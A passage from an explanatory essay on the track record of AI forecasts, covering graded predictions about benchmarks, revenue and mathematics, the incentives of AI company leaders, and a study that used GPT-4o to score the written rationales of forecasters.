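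Forecasts about the wider economy did better. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now, and there have been none. But people underestimated the share of work that AI would assist with. Most expected 4 percent at the end of 2025, about the level LEAP gives for November 2024, and the actual figure was 5.7 percent. LEAP's experts also predict that white-collar employment will grow by just 2 percent by 2030, instead of the 6.8 percent that the past trend implies, but it is too early to tell whether they are right.

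The largest miss was in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. LEAP's experts came closer, though their question also counted cases where AI "substantially assists" with a solution. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), they gave this a 10 percent chance by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. Todd said 7 percent by the end of 2027.

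The panelists' written reasons from that wave may explain why so many of them were wrong. Those with low forecasts noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, and argued that the rest would need new concepts that current AI could not produce. Some also cited the prize rules, which require at least two years between publishing a solution and receiving an award. The low probability for 2027 may therefore partly reflect doubts about how quickly anyone would recognize a proof, rather than about AI's ability.

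Todd chose which forecasts to score, and the sample is small, with only five formal forecasts of Todd's own. Three outcomes fell inside the stated range and two fell far above it. The timing also favors Todd's conclusion. If someone predicts a record score of 32 percent by the end of the year and a model scores 94 percent in September, the forecast has already failed, but a forecast that is too high can't fail until the year is over. Grading such forecasts in October therefore makes underestimates look more common than they are. For example, Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion may prove too high, but it was still open.

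A survey whose questions have all been resolved shows more mixed results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 people who answered AI Digest's questions about 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. The median was too high for a test of fixing software bugs (88 percent forecast, 81 actual) and too low for a cybersecurity test (62 forecast, 82 actual). Most respondents were early in AI careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They also had some help, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath record from 2 percent to 24 around the time they answered.

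"Almost everyone" in Todd's title is therefore too strong for benchmarks, but it is more accurate for revenue. Respondents to the AI Digest survey were unusually bullish about AI, yet their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of three leading AI companies at the end of 2025 was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion.

### How AI 2027 has fared

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues included many numbers in their scenario, *AI 2027*, that people could check later, and they have graded it twice. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in the scenario. *AI 2027* predicted that a model would score 85 percent on a test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5 percent. OpenAI's market value reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, while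 its annualized revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

The 65 percent figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 graded predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. If each prediction counts equally, the average pace rises to 75 percent and the median to 84 percent. The authors instead gave each category equal weight because they care more about what AI can do than about how much hardware companies have. Their choice of the less flattering method is somewhat reassuring.

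A published graph predicting how quickly AI would become able to complete longer coding tasks contained an error, so the prediction can be graded in two ways. Progress has been 1.04 times as fast as the model should have predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as the published line, which a strict grader would use.

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised the overall estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. They had dropped the predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025, so progress had not necessarily sped up by that much. They acknowledged some clear misses. As far as they could tell, China's government had not merged the country's AI projects, and a survey measure of how much the public cares about AI had barely moved, which they called their biggest error.

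Todd ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period, and that seems fair. Few others made so many specific predictions, and the scenario was far closer to what happened than the view that AI progress was about to stall. But the predictions whose dates have passed are about the early part of the story, where existing trends continue. No graded prediction tests the scenario's controversial claim that AI would then take over AI research and become superintelligent within about a year. Its authors guessed in February that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to say with much confidence whether this process would begin in 2027.

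### Whether short-range skill carries over

Skill at forecasting may not transfer from one subject to another, even over short periods. AI forecasting systems offer a good test of this, because they have improved so quickly on ordinary questions. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) introduced a continually updated test on questions about future events, and the best language models were then clearly worse than superforecasters. That autumn, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* described a disagreement between the forecaster Nate Silver, who thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best people, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who said one or two. In July 2026 the institute reported that AI had reached parity.

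*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that by November, specialized AI forecasters were equaling or beating top humans on traditional questions, with general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind. Superforecasters had not expected this so soon. In a February LEAP survey discussed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), their median date for AI winning on this test was 2028.

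Some of the evidence for parity is weaker than it looks. Many ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters receive the market's current price, which is already a good forecast. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 human and AI entrants with that price. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than they would have done by copying it, and none beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of entrants. The superforecasters' median was one of two entrants that came close. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, also disputed the claims of parity. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put the superforecasters' Brier score on market questions at about 0.039, compared with 0.059 for the best AI. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison, but its figures illustrate how results differ by type of question and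 version of the leaderboard.

AI and human forecasters are both very good at ordinary questions, such as those about elections and prices, but Alexander reports that both have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. AI solved one within months, which gave the forecast a Brier score of about 0.90. Some of the experts Alexander consulted doubted that AI is an exception. A few surprising years could be bad luck, particularly if the same unexpected advance caused most of the misses. Still, the repeated underestimates are a reason not to assume that forecasters who do well on elections will do as well on AI.

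AI forecasters also did much worse on conditional questions, which are about what will happen if something else does, than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before Alexander wrote. They have probably improved since, but the experts thought they still trailed the best superforecasters. Many of the forecasts that policymakers care about are conditional. The AI Futures Project's timelines, for example, assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

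It is even harder to check whether good short-range forecasters are also good at long-range forecasts. Suppose two forecasters both expect current trends to continue until 2029, but one thinks progress will then stall for decades and the other thinks AI will begin to improve itself. They will get the same score on every question that comes due before 2029, even though their dates for AGI might be 40 years apart.

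Epoch AI found that, in the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass human workers at every task by 2030 did about as well on the questions for 2025 as people who expected it later. The second group did very slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. One reason the results were so similar is that a person can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think they are a poor guide to how soon AI will do people's jobs.

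The persuasion tournament was set up partly to look for a connection between participants' forecasting accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI by 2100. Its organizers measured accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and found that all the correlations with the risk estimates were close to zero. A reader therefore can't decide whose estimate for 2100 to believe by looking up who has been most accurate so far.

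That result is limited because the participants were all fairly similar in accuracy, and 38 questions, only some of them about AI, measure accuracy imprecisely. Both problems would tend to hide any connection. There is also some evidence that accuracy does not drop immediately as forecasts look further ahead. Prieto found no clear difference in accuracy between Metaculus forecasts that came due in under a year and those that took around two. But nobody has comparable evidence for forecasts 20 or 50 years ahead.

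Debate has not resolved the disagreement either. After the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who still disagreed about AI. The worried group, all experts on the subject, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe before 2100 at 20 percent. The sceptical group, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12 percent. Together they looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

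The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and experts gave it 9 percent. If he does affirm it, both groups will score badly, and the superforecasters will score worse. If he doesn't, both will have nearly perfect Brier scores on that question, and readers will learn very little about which group is right about the rest of the century.

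## Who makes the forecast and what they stand to gain

When track records don't show which forecasters are more reliable, readers often look at their motives. Nearly everyone who publishes forecasts about AI gains money, influence or readers from being believed. These interests can distort even honest forecasts, and they can push a predicted date later as well as earlier.

### How honest forecasts add up to a biased picture

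Suppose AI will reach some ability in 2035, and forecasters' dates for it are spread evenly from 2025 to 2045, so their average is correct. If reporters quote only the earliest tenth of the forecasts, the dates that reach the public will average 2026, which is nine years too early, even if every forecaster was sincere.

Similar selection happens before reporters get involved. The field attracts optimists, and event organizers invite the heads of the largest companies to describe the future. Taylor warns in *2025 in AI predictions* that any collection of notable short-range predictions will lean toward optimism, because people who expect an uneventful year rarely announce it.

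The boldest version of a forecast tends to spread most widely. In the transcript of Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said on March 10, 2025 that models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields were two, three or "maybe four" years away, which means 2027 to 2029. He put his confidence at "maybe 70 or 80 percent", which leaves a real chance that they arrive later. In the same month, Anthropic told the US government that it expected such systems "in late 2026 or early 2027". Redwood Research treated these earlier dates as the company's official forecast.

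Public attention also rewards different behavior than a Brier score does, because audiences remember the person who predicted a surprise and forget the dozens whose predicted surprises never came. A forecaster may unknowingly respond by publishing the more striking of two numbers that both seem defensible.

### What different forecasters gain

A forecast of powerful AI within a few years can help an AI company attract investors, staff and customers. In a video for prospective investors released on November 10, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's and other major illnesses would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade", according to Financial Express' *'Cancer, Alzheimer's will be relics of the past'*. Anthropic's shares began trading about a week later, but nobody can show that the forecast was wrong until the mid-2030s.

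The forecast that best serves a company can also change. In June 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that entire categories of jobs could vanish. The next year, as OpenAI and Anthropic prepared to list their shares, Altman said he was "delighted to be wrong" about how many entry-level office jobs AI would have eliminated by then, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei walk back their AI job apocalypse predictions*. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, too, began to describe automation as a way of making workers more productive. Reassurance suited both companies then, but it also fitted the evidence, since the Yale Budget Lab had found no major shift in the jobs most exposed to AI. Outsiders can't tell from the timing whether the companies' interests or the evidence mattered more.

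Safety organizations depend on donors and officials who take the dangers seriously, so they gain from alarming forecasts with near dates. Yet some have published forecasts that went against this interest. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization that thinks society is badly underprepared, gave Anthropic's date only about a 6 percent chance in November 2025. Sarma and colleagues note that Kokotajlo, best known for "AI 2027", moved his date back to about 2030 in late 2025. He brought it forward again in 2026.

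Sceptics who have taken a public position also have a reputation to protect. Todd recounts that when Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, predicted rapid progress in AI mathematics, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Marcus was wrong about that. But Taylor graded 12 predictions about 2025 and marked only one fully correct, Marcus's prediction that no AI system would complete more than four of an agreed set of hard tasks that year. News outlets can also sell doubt. The Decoder follows its article on Altman and Amodei with an advertisement for "AI News Without the Hype".

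A consultancy that advises businesses on AI gains most from predicting large changes that will arrive soon but that clients can manage with help. Clients would have no reason to hire the firm if they expected AI to do little, and little reason if they expected it to soon make their whole business worthless. Readers can check whether a forecast leads directly to a service the firm sells.

Interests can also affect the measurements. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score, according to Sarma and colleagues. The arrangement is a reason to want results on problems that no AI company has seen, though it doesn't show that the score was inflated.

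### What company leaders predicted and what happened

At the March 2025 event, Amodei also made a forecast about programming that people still argue over. He described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in 12 months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...". Business Insider's report, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), opened with the second statement, although Amodei had presented it only as a possibility.

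As a forecast about all software, it clearly failed. After the six months were up, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade it, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40 percent of all code and 20 to 25 percent of the code in finished products. A chatbot's summary is weak evidence for the exact figures, but they fall so far short of the forecast that this hardly matters.

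The forecast was closer to correct inside Anthropic. In October 2025, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote about half of the code the company added to its shared codebase, and around 90 percent on a minority of teams. Amodei had just called the prediction "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked whether he meant all of the company's code, he said "on many teams", but reporters repeated his first answer.

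In January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding product, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's share prospectus gives a more cautious figure, stating that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to Tahiti Infos' *Le patron d'Anthropic se défend de vouloir "céder le libre arbitre humain" à l'IA* (2026). The prospectus is the better source because companies can face lawsuits over false statements in one. Within Anthropic, the forecast therefore came true between four months and a year late. But Redwood Research guessed that even a 90 percent share would make engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code with little value.

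Elon Musk's forecasts have done worse. In 2024 he wrote that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year". Taylor graded this mostly false but noted that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. In 2025 Musk said that superintelligence, which he defined as AI smarter than any human at anything, might arrive that year and would otherwise arrive "next year for sure", a deadline now less than four weeks away.

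Schmidt's forecast was much more accurate. In 2025 he thought it likely that people would see "world-class mathematicians emerge in the next one year that are AI based". Todd dates the forecast to July, and AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem 14 months later. In November 2026, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the Millennium Prize Problems, according to Zvi's *AI #196*.

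OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to exaggerate, but its forecast on the same subject was too cautious by about two years. In 2025 it wrote that it expected AI to be "capable of making very small discoveries" in 2026, and that it was fairly confident of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond.

Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 is still unresolved. In January 2026, Amodei still gave 2026 or 2027 as the date, according to Digital Watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026). By June, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that such systems were likely if the trends continued for "only a year or two longer", which allows dates up to mid-2028. His description of powerful AI includes proving unsolved theorems, which AI now does, and writing extremely good novels, but in late November Zvi still considered AI "remarkably bad" at writing. Redwood Research proposed that the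 prediction be considered clearly failed if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't automate AI research, other scientific work that people can do remotely, or most remote office jobs.

Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that progress had gone "about as I expected", with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin is reasonable for a forecast covering a decade, but almost any miss on a forecast with a window of three to six months would fall within it.

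### Why Todd and the tallies disagree

Todd, who found leaders only slightly too optimistic, suggested reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. In AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), by contrast, only one of the five settled forecasts came true, a bet by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The misses include Amodei's forecast about code, Musk's about 2025 and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

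The claims each of them chose are part of the explanation. The ledger deliberately collects the "loudest" predictions, and the first to be settled are those with the shortest deadlines, which are often the most aggressive. Five is also a tiny sample. Todd's rule has a different weakness, because Todd proposed it after seeing what happened. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) is the most selective. It lists only predictions that have failed or are still open, so it could grow very long even if most predictions came true.

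Results also depend on how strictly graders read the claims. Marking forecasts only as right or wrong ignores how late the predicted event happened. Taylor correctly marks as false a 60 percent forecast by Aidan McLau that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. AI solved one about nine months after that deadline, while the median researcher in AI Impacts' survey was off by decades. McLau's forecast would therefore have been far more useful than the survey's median for planning for the effects of AI on mathematics.

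Amodei's forecast also looks less bad when scored as a probability. Redwood Research inferred from his words a roughly 65 percent chance of success within six months. If that is right, his miss has a Brier score of about 0.42, where lower is better. That is poor, but it is less than half the score of the forecasters who nearly ruled out an AI solution to a Millennium Prize Problem in 2026.

A grader can also test a different claim from the one the forecaster made. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" and that people should stop training them. The AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3 percent between 2014 and 2023. The increase shows that his advice was bad, but his prediction was about capability, and testing it would require comparing the accuracy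 of machines and doctors.

Todd's rule works fairly well for narrow tasks such as writing code and proving theorems, where leaders' predictions came true months late, but it works badly for sweeping claims. In April 2025, Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, predicted that AI employees with their own memories, roles and passwords would be working in large companies within a year. Futurism's *Today Is the Day Anthropic Promised That Fully Autonomous Employees Would Be Tearing Through the Business World* (2026) called this "dead wrong" a year later. These are only a few cases, but they suggest adding a year to a leader's date for a specific task and giving little weight to dates for AI that does everything.

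### Whether spending counts as evidence

Executives who commit the sums now going into AI probably believe at least some of what they say about it, because spending is a more costly signal than talk. Sarma and colleagues treat investment as an implicit forecast and put AI infrastructure spending by companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta at more than $300 billion a year. The most ambitious project of the 1980s AI boom, a knowledge base called Cyc, received roughly $500 million over a decade, so one year of today's spending would pay for it about 600 times.

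The same researchers object that the firms that spend the most are often the ones making the most aggressive forecasts, so the spending and the forecast are one opinion expressed twice. Firms may also spend because they fear a rival will get there first, or because they have few other attractive uses for so much cash. Sarma and colleagues still rate investment as a highly robust signal, which is hard to reconcile with their objection because they say their ratings reflect consistency and independence.

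Companies can spend heavily on AI without believing that AGI is likely. If success would return ten times the outlay, a 10 percent chance of it is enough to break even on average. Data centers can also earn money by running today's models, even if AGI never arrives. Investment is therefore decent evidence that companies expect to sell a lot of AI, but weak evidence for any particular AGI date. Outside shareholders partly check the companies' judgment, but they too rely on what the companies tell them.

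### Forecasts that change what they predict

Investment can also help make a forecast come true. Moore's Law began as an observation that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a regular pace, and the semiconductor industry then used it as a baseline for planning. Sarma and colleagues recount that Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't match that pace. A confident AI forecast can likewise attract the money and talent that speed up progress.

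Company leaders have even more direct control over whether some of their predictions come true. Amodei could raise the share of code that Claude writes by telling Anthropic's engineers to use Claude more. Redwood Research points out that staff who use AI as much as possible, to learn how it works and test their own product, raise that share without producing much more. A leader's forecast about their own company is partly a plan, so if it comes true, that is better evidence that the company can carry out plans than that the leader can predict other things.

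A warning can make the event it predicts less likely. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of a major AI-assisted cyberattack next year, and companies respond with defenses that cut the chance to 10 percent. If no attack comes, the forecaster's Brier score is 0.09, worse than the 0.01 for someone who said 10 percent, even though the warning helped reduce the risk. Warnings that offer no hope may instead make the event more likely. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, calls the belief that doom is inevitable "self-fulfilling", presumably because people who hold it have no reason to try to prevent it.

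Forecasters can deal with this by giving two probabilities, one for what will happen and one for what would happen if nobody responded. The second is void if people do respond. Forecasters have to say beforehand which responses would count, so that they can't use this exception to excuse any wrong forecast.

### What an interest does and doesn't show

A reader might give some ability a 30 percent chance of arriving by 2028 and then hear a chief executive predict that it will. The reader thinks the executive would say this 90 percent of the time if the ability were coming, and 80 percent of the time if it weren't. The reader's estimate should rise to about 33 percent. A statement that someone would make almost as often either way is weak evidence, but it isn't evidence for the opposite conclusion.

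Futurism goes further and infers from the executives' financial incentives that they are not "good-faith messengers with valuable insights to share". It cites Amodei's forecast about code as an utter failure. The forecast had missed its deadline, but by then Cherny had already reported that AI was writing nearly all of Anthropic's code. That would have surprised a reader who had dismissed the forecast as a sales pitch.

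People with the same interests also make different forecasts, which those interests can't explain. When Amodei named 2026 or 2027 at Davos, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and also benefits from excitement about AI, gave human-level abilities a 50 percent chance by the end of the decade. A forecast that goes against the forecaster's interest can still be inaccurate. OpenAI's prediction of "very small discoveries" sounded more trustworthy than a boast, but it was much too low.

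When forecasters stand to gain from a forecast, it makes sense to ask for support that doesn't depend on their word, such as measurements by outsiders or predictions that will soon be tested. Redwood Research, for example, asked Anthropic for predictions about the next three to 12 months with clear resolution criteria, including which software tasks AI will be able to do alone and how much it will speed up Anthropic's engineers.

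## What a good justification looks like

Many forecasters publish a written rationale alongside their number. A reader who can't judge its technical premises can still see whether it cites facts or only expresses a feeling, and whether the reasons fit the probability. For a long time there was little evidence on which of these features correlate with accuracy, because researchers had to read the rationales themselves or settle for counting words. Language models have made this analysis much easier.

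### How the main study worked

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, analyzed a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Participants predicted world events, such as whether six-nation talks with North Korea would resume before 2014, and the questions stayed open for weeks or months. Participants left 424,764 comments on their forecasts, but many explained nothing, including more than 37,000 that consisted of the phrase "Affirming prior forecast". The researchers used only questions with two possible answers, and kept each person's first rationale on a question if it had at least ten words. That left 55,463 rationales on 368 questions. Half of the rationales had 35 words or fewer.

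The researchers listed sixty patterns of reasoning and predicted in advance how each would relate to accuracy. One is statistical reasoning, which includes working out a base rate (how often similar events have happened in the past). Another is simplification bias, or treating a complex situation as simple. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to score every rationale on each pattern, given the question and the forecaster's probability. A score of 0 meant no sign of the pattern, 1 meant partial or mixed evidence, and 2 meant clear evidence. The scoring cost about $400 in total.

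Next, a statistical procedure combined the marks into a single score. It gave more weight to patterns that predicted accuracy well and dropped those that added little. For single forecasts, the researchers calculated the weights from four fifths of the questions and tested them on the other fifth, then repeated this with a different fifth each time until they had used every question for testing. This helps keep coincidences in the data from inflating the results.

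They measured a single forecast's accuracy by comparing its Brier score with that of the median of the 11 forecasts before it, so nobody gained by answering easy questions. They measured a forecaster's accuracy by averaging that person's results, relative to other people's on the same questions, over at least ten questions in a season.

### Which reasons went with accuracy

The rationale score had a correlation of .19 with the accuracy of single forecasts and .51 with the accuracy of forecasters, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. If scores and accuracy both followed bell curves, which is a simplification, the forecast with the higher-scoring rationale would be more accurate in about 56 percent of pairs. For pairs of forecasters, the figure would be about 67 percent, higher largely because luck averages out over many questions.

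The strongest positive sign of accuracy was a justification that matched the forecast's probabilities, with the highest probability given to the outcome described as most likely and the doubt in the words consistent with the size of the number. Verifiable facts, concrete detail and attention to the time left before the deadline were also associated with better accuracy. Gut feeling, oversimplification, one-sided evidence, vague generalities and extreme confidence were associated with worse accuracy. Of the 23 patterns with a clear relation to the accuracy of single forecasts, 21 were in the direction the researchers had predicted.

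These signs don't work as a simple checklist. Extreme confidence had the largest negative weight for single forecasts, yet calling an outcome inevitable or impossible had a positive one. Some events are close to impossible within a few weeks, so firm language may be a bad sign mainly when the evidence doesn't support it. Causal reasoning appeared in 77 percent of rationales and statistical reasoning in only 19 percent, but causal reasoning had a slightly negative weight once the procedure accounted for the other patterns. Some common advice remains untested because hardly anyone followed it. Fewer than 1 percent of rationales broke the problem into parts, assessed the reliability of a source or tested how sensitive a statistical estimate was to its assumptions.

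The score is more useful for identifying weak forecasts than for picking the best ones. The researchers ranked the forecasts by score and split them into nine equal groups. The lowest group's Brier scores were on average 0.13 worse than the crowd's, and the third-lowest group's were 0.04 worse. Within the middle and top thirds, Brier scores improved by only 0.01 and 0.02. A reader can therefore discount a forecast with a poor rationale, but has little reason to prefer a forecast with an excellent rationale to one with a decent one.

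A track record is still the better guide to a forecaster. When the researchers used each season to predict the next, a forecaster's past accuracy correlated at .70 with their new accuracy, compared with .55 for the rationale score. For single forecasts, the rationale score did slightly better, at .16 against .13. A rationale is also available immediately.

None of this shows that better reasons cause better forecasts. The tournament partly tested this, because its organizers trained a random selection of participants in probability. Karvetski and colleagues compared 214 newcomers who had the training with 199 who didn't. The trained group's rationales contained more facts and more statistical reasoning. The trained group also seemed more accurate in the first season, though the difference could have been chance. Over all three seasons, the groups were almost equally accurate. People can apparently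 learn to write better rationales without becoming noticeably better forecasters.

### Readers reward length

In the tournament's last season, other participants rated some of the rationales for usefulness on a five-point scale, using a checklist of good forecasting practice. Karvetski and colleagues compared the average ratings of 5,190 rationales with the language model's scores, and later repeated the comparison with data from a 2025 experiment. The table gives the correlations with accuracy.

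| Guide to accuracy | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament: rationale score | .23 | .50 |
| Tournament: human ratings | .07 | .40 |
| 2025 experiment: rationale score | .16 | .46 |
| 2025 experiment: human ratings | .19 | .33 |

In the tournament, the human ratings had a correlation of .62 with the square root of a justification's word count, but length had almost no relation to the accuracy of a forecast. The raters also liked facts, but they hardly penalized extreme confidence, which was the strongest warning sign. They often disagreed with each other, and the average correlation between two raters' marks was .33.

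The comparison was somewhat unfair to the raters, however. They saw only the text, while the language model was also given the probability, so they couldn't judge whether the two fit together. The researchers had also fitted the score's weights to the outcomes of earlier seasons, an advantage the raters lacked. And GPT-4o's training data probably covered the events of 2011 to 2015, so the model might have marked rationales down because they argued for things that never happened.

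The 2025 experiment addressed this last problem, because its questions resolved well after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. Participants gave ranges for numerical quantities instead of probabilities. With the old weights, the rationale score predicted accuracy about as well as before, so the model's memory of events can't explain most of the original result. But this time human ratings predicted the accuracy of single forecasts better than the score did. The raters were asked how much each rationale helped them revise their own forecast, which may be a better question than how well it follows a checklist. With one result each way, it is unclear whether people or language models are better at judging a single rationale. The preference for length appeared in both experiments, with a correlation of .53 in the newer data.

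These raters had worked on the same questions themselves. People who know less about a subject may rely even more on how an explanation looks. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 179 people explanations that language models had written for their answers to quiz and exam questions. The explanations came in three lengths and expressed three levels of confidence. Longer explanations made readers more confident in the answer even when the extra text didn't make it more likely to be right. In a separate experiment with the models' usual explanations, readers overestimated how often the answers were correct. Their judgments improved when the wording reflected the model's own confidence. The models are now old, but the preference for length came from the readers.

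*Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts* (Kotamraju and Blanco, 2021), an earlier study, seems to favor longer rationales. Kotamraju and Blanco trained a neural network to combine 96,664 forecasts from a public website into a daily answer to each question. Adding the written justifications raised the share of days on which the answer was right from 78.8 to 80.8 percent. The benefit seemed greatest on the hardest quarter of questions, where the best version of the network was right on 64 percent of days, compared with 29 percent for a weighted vote. But the study defined the hardest questions as those on which simple voting had done worst, so almost any different method would have looked good on them.

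Kotamraju and Blanco also read 400 justifications from days when the network was wrong. Among the justifications for wrong predictions, 78 percent had fewer than about 20 words, compared with 65 percent of those for correct predictions. One forecaster's full justification for predicting that Google's AlphaGo program would lose to the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 was "Software isn't good enough yet". AlphaGo won the match. Karvetski and colleagues had already removed every rationale under ten words, so both studies can be right about length if a rationale of a few words is a bad sign but extra length beyond that adds little.

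### Two invented rationales for the same milestone

Suppose that in December 2026 two people forecast whether, by the end of 2028, an AI system will have kept a small company's accounts for a full year without human correction and then passed an outside audit. Both rationales below, including the facts in them, are invented. The marks were assigned by hand using the study's definitions.

| Poor rationale (invented) | Mark |
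|---|---|
| "There is no way this won't happen." | Extreme confidence: 2 |
| "Bookkeeping is just numbers, and computers have always been good with numbers." | Oversimplification: 2 |
| "A friend in accounting showed me a demo last week and it was flawless." | One-sided evidence: 2 |
| "I just have a feeling that the doubters aren't paying attention." | Gut feeling: 2 |
| "My forecast is 65 percent." | Mismatch between text and number: 2 |

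The 65 percent forecast leaves a 35 percent chance of failure, which the first line ruled out. The writer either doesn't believe what they wrote or didn't think about the number.

| Good rationale (invented) | Mark |
|---|---|
| "The audit takes three months, so the year has to start by October 2027, ten months from now." | Attention to timing: 2 |
| "In this year's trial at 50 small firms, the best system got through one quarter without corrections at 15 of them, up from 6 last year." | Verifiable facts: 2 |
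| "At 30 percent a quarter, any one firm has under a 1 percent chance of four clean quarters in a row, but the chance that at least one of 50 firms manages it is about one in three." | Statistical reasoning: 2 |
| "Better systems should raise that, but nobody has announced a trial that lasts a year." | Conflicting considerations: 2 |
| "I'd go up to 60 percent if such a trial starts by next summer." | Conditions for changing the forecast: 2 |
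| "My forecast is 30 percent." | Fit between text and number: 2 |

The study's combined score gave no weight to conflicting considerations or conditions for changing the forecast, although the researchers had expected both to help. The other four marks were associated with better accuracy. Whether people who consider many sides of an issue forecast better in general is a broader question.

Even so, the good rationale makes a serious mistake by treating each quarter as independent, as if a firm that succeeded in the spring were no more likely than any other to succeed in the summer. If the same 15 firms succeed every time because their accounts are simple, a year-long trial would almost certainly produce a success, and the forecast should depend mainly on whether anyone runs such a trial. Forecasters get credit under the marking scheme for using statistics, whether or not they use them correctly,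 so someone still has to check the argument.

The forecast with the poor rationale could also get the better score. If the event happens, the Brier scores are 0.12 for that forecast and 0.49 for the one with the good rationale. If it doesn't happen, they are 0.42 and 0.09.

Readers could ask a chatbot to check a rationale for these patterns, but they should give it the whole list. When Karvetski and colleagues asked GPT-4o about each pattern separately in a test on 500 rationales, it reported a clear mismatch between text and number in 497. This did not happen when the prompt included all sixty definitions, perhaps because the related patterns helped the model tell them apart. Newer models may do better, but asking a chatbot only whether a forecast oversimplifies makes it more likely to answer yes.

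### What changes for long-range questions about AI

The tournament's questions were about world affairs and closed within months. Forecasts of when AI will reach some ability often extend decades ahead, and few have outcomes that researchers could use to work out which patterns deserve weight.

Base rates are an example of what might change. The panelists who doubted that AI would soon help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem cited mathematicians' slow progress and the prize rules. By the study's definitions, these reasons include facts, statistical reasoning, attention to timing and a close reading of the resolution criteria. AI solved one of the problems in 2026. The base rate was correct, but it described how quickly people solve such problems without much help from AI. Base rates work best when the future resembles the past, and people often disagree about whether it will in long-range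 AI forecasts.

Prizes for good reasons have not prevented large errors about AI. Participants in the 2022 persuasion tournament could win prizes for good rationales, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, yet both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. When teams summarized their arguments about when advanced AI would arrive, those who doubted it would come soon cited the poor record of forecasts about advanced AI, while those who expected it sooner cited recent progress that had outpaced predictions. Both arguments cite facts about past forecasting errors, and either could score well under a marking scheme.

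Attention to timing may also mean something different on long-range questions. If a question closes in six weeks, the short time left is usually a good reason to expect no change. If it closes in 2045, there is time for several breakthroughs or for a long stall, and forecasters can't tell which will happen from the number of years left. The warning about extreme confidence probably carries over better. Some of the worst recent scores on AI questions went to people who had nearly ruled out what happened, although those cases are few and related.

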